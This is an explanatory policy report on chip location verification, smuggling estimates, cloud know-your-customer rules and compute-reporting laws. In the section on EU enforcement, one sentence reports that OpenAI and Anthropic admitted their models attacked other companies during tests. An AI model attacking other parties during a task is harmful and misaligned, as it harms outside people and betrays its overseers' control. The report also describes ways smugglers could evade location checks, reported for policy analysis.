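Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal had 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. An inspector who can't rule out a faster radio link should use the 1,500 km limit.

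The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit at the speed of light. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A chip that is where it should be can therefore fail the test if its network is slow. But a smuggler can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore by routing its replies through a machine there, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

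The closer the border is to the server, the faster the reply must be. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signed reply to a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need the reply in about a millisecond, which leaves very little time for network and chip delays. Using more servers helps because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

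Timing is precise enough to show which country a chip is in, but usually not which building. Checking a registry that lists chips by data center would require a trusted server at each site, or a visit. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says timing is much less precise than GPS, but prefers it because GPS signals are easier to fake. It also recommends combining timing with a central registry, since a chip's location is of little use unless someone knows where the chip is supposed to be.

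Internet addresses are weaker evidence of where a chip is. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, through monitoring pages their operators had left public. Lava cautioned that a proxy could route traffic through China while the chips are elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). A quick signed reply from the chips to a server outside China would have settled the question.

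### Pings compared with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the available methods. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in September 2026. It covers five families of methods, the last of which has three variants, and assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*

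| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips for checking | No |
| Video inspection | Inspectors watch a video of the site | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the chips in a data center | No |
| Geolocation: GPS | Satellite signals give the position | No |
| Geolocation: network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest its position | No |
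| Geolocation: ping | Signal delay limits the distance | Yes |

None of the rejected methods is secure enough. For example, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage a video tour or generate the footage with AI.

To choose between the two methods that passed, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Robustness screening is meant to find results like this, but the result still depends on the model, because any way of cheating that the researchers left out would be missing from every scenario.

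Detections per dollar also don't show how much smuggling a method would catch in total. Suppose $1 million spent on pings finds 500 diverted chips, and $5 million spent on inspections finds 1,000. Pings find more chips per million dollars (500 compared with 200), but spending more on them won't find the remaining diverted chips if those chips never respond to pings. Feldgoise recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on leads, and would initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

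Inspections have also failed. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* says the inspectors are often local salespeople at Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, who have a reason to keep selling. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In a case involving $510 million of servers, the accused allegedly showed American inspectors dummy machines and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. A dummy would fail the signature check, so an inspector who also pinged the chips during the visit would have a good chance of detecting it.

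### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip can respond to a ping only if it has power and a connection. Smugglers can keep their chips off the internet or leave them idle in a warehouse until they find a buyer. But a missing response doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, because honest owners also have chips in storage or under repair, and some isolate their data centers from the internet for security.

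Location checks can still narrow the search. Suppose a country has imported a million chips, smugglers have diverted 1% of them, and none of the diverted chips respond. Another 3% don't respond for ordinary reasons. Inspectors then have about 40,000 unresponsive chips to investigate, of which 10,000 have been diverted. A chip picked at random from this group has a one in four chance of being diverted, compared with one in a hundred for a chip picked from all the imports. Inspectors would have an even better lead if 5,000 chips at one site stopped responding in the same week.

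Pings work only if owners are required to explain why a chip has stopped responding for a long time. Otherwise, smugglers could disconnect their chips, and pings would catch only those who were careless. Even with that requirement, a company that existed only to buy and divert chips might have closed by the time anyone asked.

A more serious weakness is that the ping locates whatever holds the secret key, which might not be the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, another device near the server can answer the ping while the chip works in China. Designers can make extraction difficult, but the smuggler has the chip and plenty of time. Older chips are also less well protected. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia expected to offer location checks first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features,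 and was still exploring how to support the older Hopper and Ampere models.

Hardware fingerprints, which Tee and Happel tested in 2026, could provide a second check. Manufacturing variations make each chip behave slightly differently, and these differences might identify a chip even after someone has copied its key. A useful fingerprint would have to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, stay the same as a chip heats up and ages, and be hard to imitate. It would also have to be part of the timed reply. Otherwise the nearby device could answer the ping on time while the distant chip supplied the fingerprint later.

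Pings may still make smuggling more expensive, even if smugglers can evade them. Feldgoise expects the added cost to deter some smuggling, but thinks nobody can know how much.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because nobody counts the chips that get through undetected. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. She compares their combined computing power to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers in early 2026. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites 140,000 for 2024 alone.

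Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents rather than counting them. Court cases and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI compute.

Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. The documented chips imply a total of almost 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents if half goes undetected, and almost 3 million if 90% does. The top of Epoch AI's range would mean that outsiders have already found a little under a fifth of the smuggled chips. That may be right, but there is little to check it against except court cases, which are probably not typical of smuggling.

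According to The Vanguard USA, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, and called it a drop in the bucket compared with the computing power China already has. The first claim may be true, but half of one percent of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents is still 200,000, enough for twenty of the ninety-day training runs in the earlier example. The second is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which the documented diverted chips alone equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

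### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main US proposal for location verification is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, the original bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories, required a "chip security mechanism" before export, and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

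The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

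The duty applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would not be covered until they changed hands or moved again, so a later deadline would leave more chips uncovered. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the department used the full year, the world's stock of AI compute could, at the recent pace of growth, more than double before the duty began.

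The bill allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including on-site audits and inventories, so it does not require pings. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) also lists sworn statements from companies among the options. Rehman reads the text as letting the Commerce Department decide which to require, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for leaving the choice to companies. The difference matters a great deal because sworn statements take little effort, and a company that is prepared to smuggle chips will also be prepared to sign a false one.

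The March text requires only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. This protects companies from impossible demands, but it could also give them grounds to resist better methods, such as hardware fingerprints, if these become practical later.

The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that all the lawmakers whose consent was needed had now agreed to include it in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package.

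Even if the act passes, it will only help officials find chips, not switch them off. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors it, plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027. Under that bill, each advanced processor would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

A separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would offer whistleblowers a share of the fines from export violations they report. An employee may know that the servers on display are dummies, or that the real ones have been moved, and can report this even if the chips don't respond to location checks. The two bills would work well together, since location data could help investigators check a tip.

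### Is tracking feasible, and is it safe?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to former congressional staffers, Nvidia went further in private in 2025, saying that locating chips would take entirely new technology and still be easy to fool. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays their account, which they gave to the news site Semafor.

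Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their chips, and told Reuters that it could indicate which country the chips were in. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that each data center processor leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to Nvidia's servers for checking.

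On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States, to support audits by the Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small part of the world's stock, but too many to call the technology untested. Use at this scale doesn't show that the tool works against a customer trying to defeat it. To show that, an independent team would need to attack the tool and publish the results.

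The security objections are easier to assess if location checks are considered separately from remote shutdown. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that backdoors and kill switches would be a "gift" to hackers, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. That is a strong argument against a switch that could disable thousands of chips at once, and Foster would have to address it in his planned licensing bill. It is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act, because a chip can sign a random number without accepting commands or revealing what it is computing.

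Still, any additional software can have flaws. Lava found one in a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool that let an outsider crash the monitoring without logging in. The same tool exposed the B300s, because operators who left it open were publishing their chips' models and identifiers. A location system should therefore use a program that answers pings and reports nothing else, whereas Fleet Intelligence collects much more.

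The CAIS Action Fund responds to concerns about surveillance by saying that chipmakers would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in government backdoor. Leaving the data with chipmakers protects privacy, but it relies on them to report their own customers. A chipmaker may be slow to judge evidence credible if reporting it could mean losing a billion-dollar buyer. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by auditing a random sample of the raw results, without receiving a live feed of every chip's location.

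Some of the opposition is commercial. Industry executives warn that compulsory tracking would discourage all kinds of export deals, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to benefit, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Nvidia has chosen to impose tracking on some of its customers, which suggests it thinks it can keep them. Smaller chipmakers would have to build a comparable system with fewer sales to pay for it.

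Rehman supports the bill's aim but objects that it calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a fixed schedule. A company that knows the date can borrow servers or set up dummies. Nuclear inspectors avoid this with random or short-notice visits. The objection is right, but "periodic" also allows surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its rules without waiting for Congress to amend the bill.

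A chip can also pass every location check and still serve a Chinese company. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American firm or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, but location verification can help only with the smuggled ones.

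## Identity checks on cloud customers

Location checks can't help with rented chips, because the chips stay where their export license allows. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the top importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Operators built data centers there and rented the computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that appeared legal at the time.

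An authority that wants to know who is using these chips has to get that information from the companies that rent them out. The purpose of a know-your-customer (KYC) rule is to make that possible.

### The steps of a KYC rule

The US Commerce Department drafted a detailed KYC rule for cloud computing in January 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), contains nearly all the steps such a rule needs:

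1. Identify the customer. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider collects a name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It then verifies the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence.
2. Find the real owners. A "beneficial owner" is any individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it.
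3. Set a size at which closer checks begin. The draft required identification for every foreign account, even a free trial, and left the definition of a large AI model to later rules.
4. Watch for signs that a customer is training a large model.
5. Keep the identity records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
6. Report large training by foreign customers within 15 days. The report gives the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects the model's weights.
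7. Refuse or cut off service. The provider needs a procedure for customers it can't identify, and the government can bar particular customers, or customers from a particular country, for up to a year at a time.

In a 90-day training run, a report on day 15 would leave the government 75 days to act. But the draft gave providers at least 180 days to comply with a ban, so a customer could finish the run before its provider had to cut it off.

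The draft had no number for the third step, but a rule that BIS issued in November 2026 uses 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so the TPP is about the same whichever number format the manufacturer quotes.

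National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to exceed the threshold. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, less than a tenth of the run in the earlier example. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch a frontier training run at a single provider long before it reaches full size.

### What a provider can see

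A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It can use the rental period as the training time, which outsiders can't get from sales records. A customer who rents 500 H100s for 30 days can do at most about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so the provider can rule out a larger run in that format without looking at the customer's data.

Network traffic and power use can help show what the chips are doing. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, which produces regular swings in power use and bursts of traffic between machines. The pattern can last for weeks, with little traffic to the outside. A model that serves the public usually runs as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. Its traffic comes from outside and rises and falls with the time of day.

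Some kinds of work are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers and developers use the results to adjust its weights, so much of a training run can look like ordinary use. AI agents that work through the night also weaken the daily cycle. A customer who wants to hide a training run can add pauses or dummy traffic, though this wastes computing time the customer has paid for.

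The 2024 draft would have made providers describe their tools for detecting large training runs, but it set no minimum accuracy. The accuracy they need depends on how many jobs they have to sort. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs above a size threshold, of which 20 are large training runs, and its software recognizes 95% of training runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs, and staff could question all 68 customers. Without the size threshold, if the provider had to scan 100,000 jobs to find the same 20 runs, it would get about 5,000 false alarms. The accuracy figures are invented, and a real test would have to include customers who were trying to hide their training.

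Technical signals also don't reveal much of what a government would want to know. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expect providers to rely on customers for information about safety testing and past security breaches. A provider could use a customer's power use to check its claim to be running a chatbot, but has no similar way to check a claim about safety testing.

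### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

The 2024 proposal grew out of two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack, partly by hijacking cloud services. It required Commerce to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers, but industry opposition stalled the work. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to keep records of foreign customers training large models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

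The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of that year. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal that March. The US government has since approached the problem mainly through export controls.

Export law was hard to apply to cloud services, because for nearly twenty years cloud companies had relied on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate such rentals. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote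 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Meanwhile, BIS issued guidance under its existing powers. In May 2025, it told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling and other equipment. On 31 May 2026, it confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

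The November 2026 rule goes much further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and differs in scope from the 2024 proposal.

| | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | US cloud providers and, through them, their foreign resellers | Chip sellers and data center operators outside the United States |
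| Which customers | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Threshold | None for identification; left open for training reports | More than 12 million TPP |
| Main duty | Identify customers and report large training | Get a license |
| Data centers in the United States | Covered | Not covered |

The gap in the last row is large, since most of the AI compute sold in recent years went to the United States. A data center in Malaysia now needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. The rule doesn't cover a data center in Virginia that does the same, though sanctions or other laws might. Under the 2024 proposal, the Virginia provider would have had to identify the customer and report any large training run.

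Outside the United States, the rule requires chip sellers to obtain evidence of how a data center screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data center won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centers that already rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. An operator also needs authorization if it later turns installed chips over to such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the duty can arise years after a sale.

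Because the threshold counts computing capacity, providers mostly don't need to tell training from other uses. There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers. The rule also covers permitted customers that train models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These cases are harder to identify because power and network patterns can't show who will receive the finished model. The provider would need contracts or payment records.

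A court could still narrow the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then acted without one. The AI Overwatch Act could settle part of the question. According to The Korea Times, the White House has added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centers to the bill, and the revised text would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese remote access to them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised language for the annual defense bill in November. Even with a ban, providers would need KYC checks to know which customers it applied to.

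### How far the bank analogy holds

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner much as US banking rules do (Rapa and Evans, 2024, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*). Bank checks work best against people who use their own names or whose transactions don't fit their stated business. The checks also leave records that help investigators trace the money later.

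Shell companies can get around the 25% ownership test. If five partners each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the threshold. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the customer also falls short, with an indirect share of 24%. The test of "substantial control" should catch many of these arrangements, but a provider may see only the documents that the customer chooses to show it. The 2024 proposal also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a foreign company could present a US resident as its owner. Providers were supposed to investigate such claims with reasonable care.

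Resellers make customers harder to identify. A provider may see only one large account belonging to a reseller, and the reseller may see only another intermediary. The 2024 proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers and required them to drop a reseller within 30 days if it failed to fix known problems. Cloud providers have an advantage over banks here because they can compare a reseller's claims with how its chips are used. If a reseller claims to have 50 small customers but 8,000 of its chips are running in sync, the provider has good reason to doubt the claim.

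Large computing jobs are also easier to interrupt than payments. A transfer can be over in seconds, while a frontier training run takes months and needs thousands of chips throughout. Criminals can easily split money into small payments, but a developer that rents 700 H100s from each of 15 unconnected providers has to train one model across distant sites.

Cloud companies and chip sellers, like banks, earn money from the customers they are supposed to investigate. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not restrict exports to the company until 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. A basic identity check would have added little, because Nvidia already knew its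 customer's name. Under the new rule, Nvidia would also have to ask who was renting Megaspeed's chips.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

Foreign customers may not want an American company to record their ownership, payment details and training plans for the US government. In a report to President Emmanuel Macron, a group of French AI experts warned that the 2024 plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". US officials could answer, as Allison and Triolo point out, that the rules would at first affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced systems. That is a fair defense of the training reports, but the 2024 draft also required identity checks on every foreign account, however small. A size threshold would exempt most of those customers from the checks.

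Allison and Triolo also suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that a report had been made. This would answer much of the French objection. It wouldn't help with Chinese customers, the main target of the current US rule, unless Beijing joined the arrangement.

The cost of checks also depends on the threshold. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a thorough ownership check costs $10,000. The check would add about 0.3% to the $3.3 million bill of a customer renting 758 H100s for ninety days, but it would make no sense for a customer spending $500. Small providers would still have to pay for compliance staff and software, with fewer large customers to spread the cost over.

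American cloud companies worry about losing customers to foreign rivals. In 2024, three of them held about two-thirds of a $180 billion market, and Huawei and Alibaba were already competing with them in some countries. Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) accepts that China's remote access is a loophole but argues that the Remote Access Security Act is too broad. It warns that friendly countries will build alternatives if they think Washington can suddenly cut them off.

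This objection is stronger against the 2024 proposal than against the November 2026 rule. Under the proposal, a customer could avoid the checks by moving from an American cloud to a foreign one with the same Nvidia chips. The 2026 rule applies to the chips, so a customer can't avoid it by switching to another foreign provider that uses them. American companies' domestic data centers might gain business. A data center that wants Chinese customers without a US license would need to buy chips outside US control, such as Huawei's. The sales at risk are therefore largely Nvidia's, which helps explain why it has lobbied hard against limits on Chinese use of overseas data centers.

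## Reporting large training runs to governments

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents from it, but the biggest developers also train on chips they own, and some rent from several providers at once. As a result, often only the developer knows the total compute used to train a model. A reporting requirement obliges the developer to tell an authority that total.

The European Union has required these reports since August 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same developers, but those laws require safety documents and incident reports rather than notice of the run itself.

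### What the European notice contains

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU market. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties apply regardless of a company's revenue, and they cover companies based outside the EU that put such a model on the EU market.

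The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the notice works:

1. The developer estimates the model's total training compute before it starts the main run.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If it is below, the developer keeps track of its compute and notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has crossed the threshold or will do so.
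4. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. A promise of good safeguards isn't accepted as a reason.

The developer of the ninety-day run in the earlier example, which uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore have to notify the Commission at the planning stage. Without that rule, the Commission might hear of the run only after its total compute passed 10^25 FLOP, around day 29.

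The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer arrived at it. It doesn't have to give the location of the chips or the dates of the run, so it would be of limited use for finding hidden hardware.

The developer can keep training after it gives notice, without waiting for permission. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under *Article 52*, the European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, and can add a model that nobody reported.

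Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. The other set covered copyright and summaries of training data. As Mondaq describes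 them, neither set was mainly about checking compute figures.

The biggest gap is probably models that never reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. So a company that trained a very large model purely for its own research might not have to report it. That is a serious omission for a government worried about what developers are building, because the company could use the model to develop the next one faster.

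### Safety documents in the American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Every developer of such a model has some duties, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have more.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
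|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the heavier duties | Same | Same |
| Notice of the run itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| Main recipient | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Starts | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

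The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers above the revenue line must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover some of what the EU might miss, because they must include models the developer hasn't released, but they don't have to say how much compute a training run used.

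All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

New York comes closest to requiring advance notice. Before developing or deploying a frontier model there, a large developer must file a statement of its identity and, if it is privately held, its ownership (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The state will know who is building frontier models, but not how many training runs are under way or how big they are. Companies that only host models or build products on them are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

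The revenue test spares small firms paperwork, but it could also let a well-funded laboratory with no products train a model with 10^27 operations and avoid the heavier duties, including the summaries of internal risks. Outsiders may know least about this kind of laboratory.

The US government briefly required companies to report large training runs. Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies tell the government about planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. BIS ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed making the reports quarterly. The requirement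 ended when Trump revoked the order, before BIS had finished the rule.

Congress hasn't replaced it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a revision announced in November would let stricter state laws stand.

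### Which operations count

A developer can estimate its compute from hardware or from the model. The hardware method is the one used for the ninety-day run, from the number of chips, their speed, utilization and time. For many language models, the other method is

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the ninety-day run.

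Either way, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP, send no notice, and then use 1.2 × 10^25, which requires one. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so anyone estimating compute from chip speeds also needs to know which number format the developer used.

Deciding which compute to include in the total is harder. The EU's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, but its guidelines make exceptions.

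| Work | Counts toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research | No |

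In reinforcement learning, producing the trial answers can take more compute than adjusting the weights. The guidelines don't name these answers, but they resemble private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should probably count even if the developer throws most of them away. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves out this compute, so a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning should use the hardware method, at least for that stage.

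Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, shows how much the exceptions can matter. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a 20-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold. If the large model's training counted too, the total would be 3.5 × 10^25. If the developer kept only a tenth of the generated text, generating enough would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the small model over the threshold even without counting the large model's training.

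Lawyers disagree about the distillation exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the guidelines count the original model's compute, so distilled versions stay covered. But under the annex on counting compute, the original model's training need not be included. Another passage of the guidelines treats later development by the same company as part of one model's life, so a company's own distilled models could still fall under the original's duties. The annex seems the better guide when a company distills somebody else's model.

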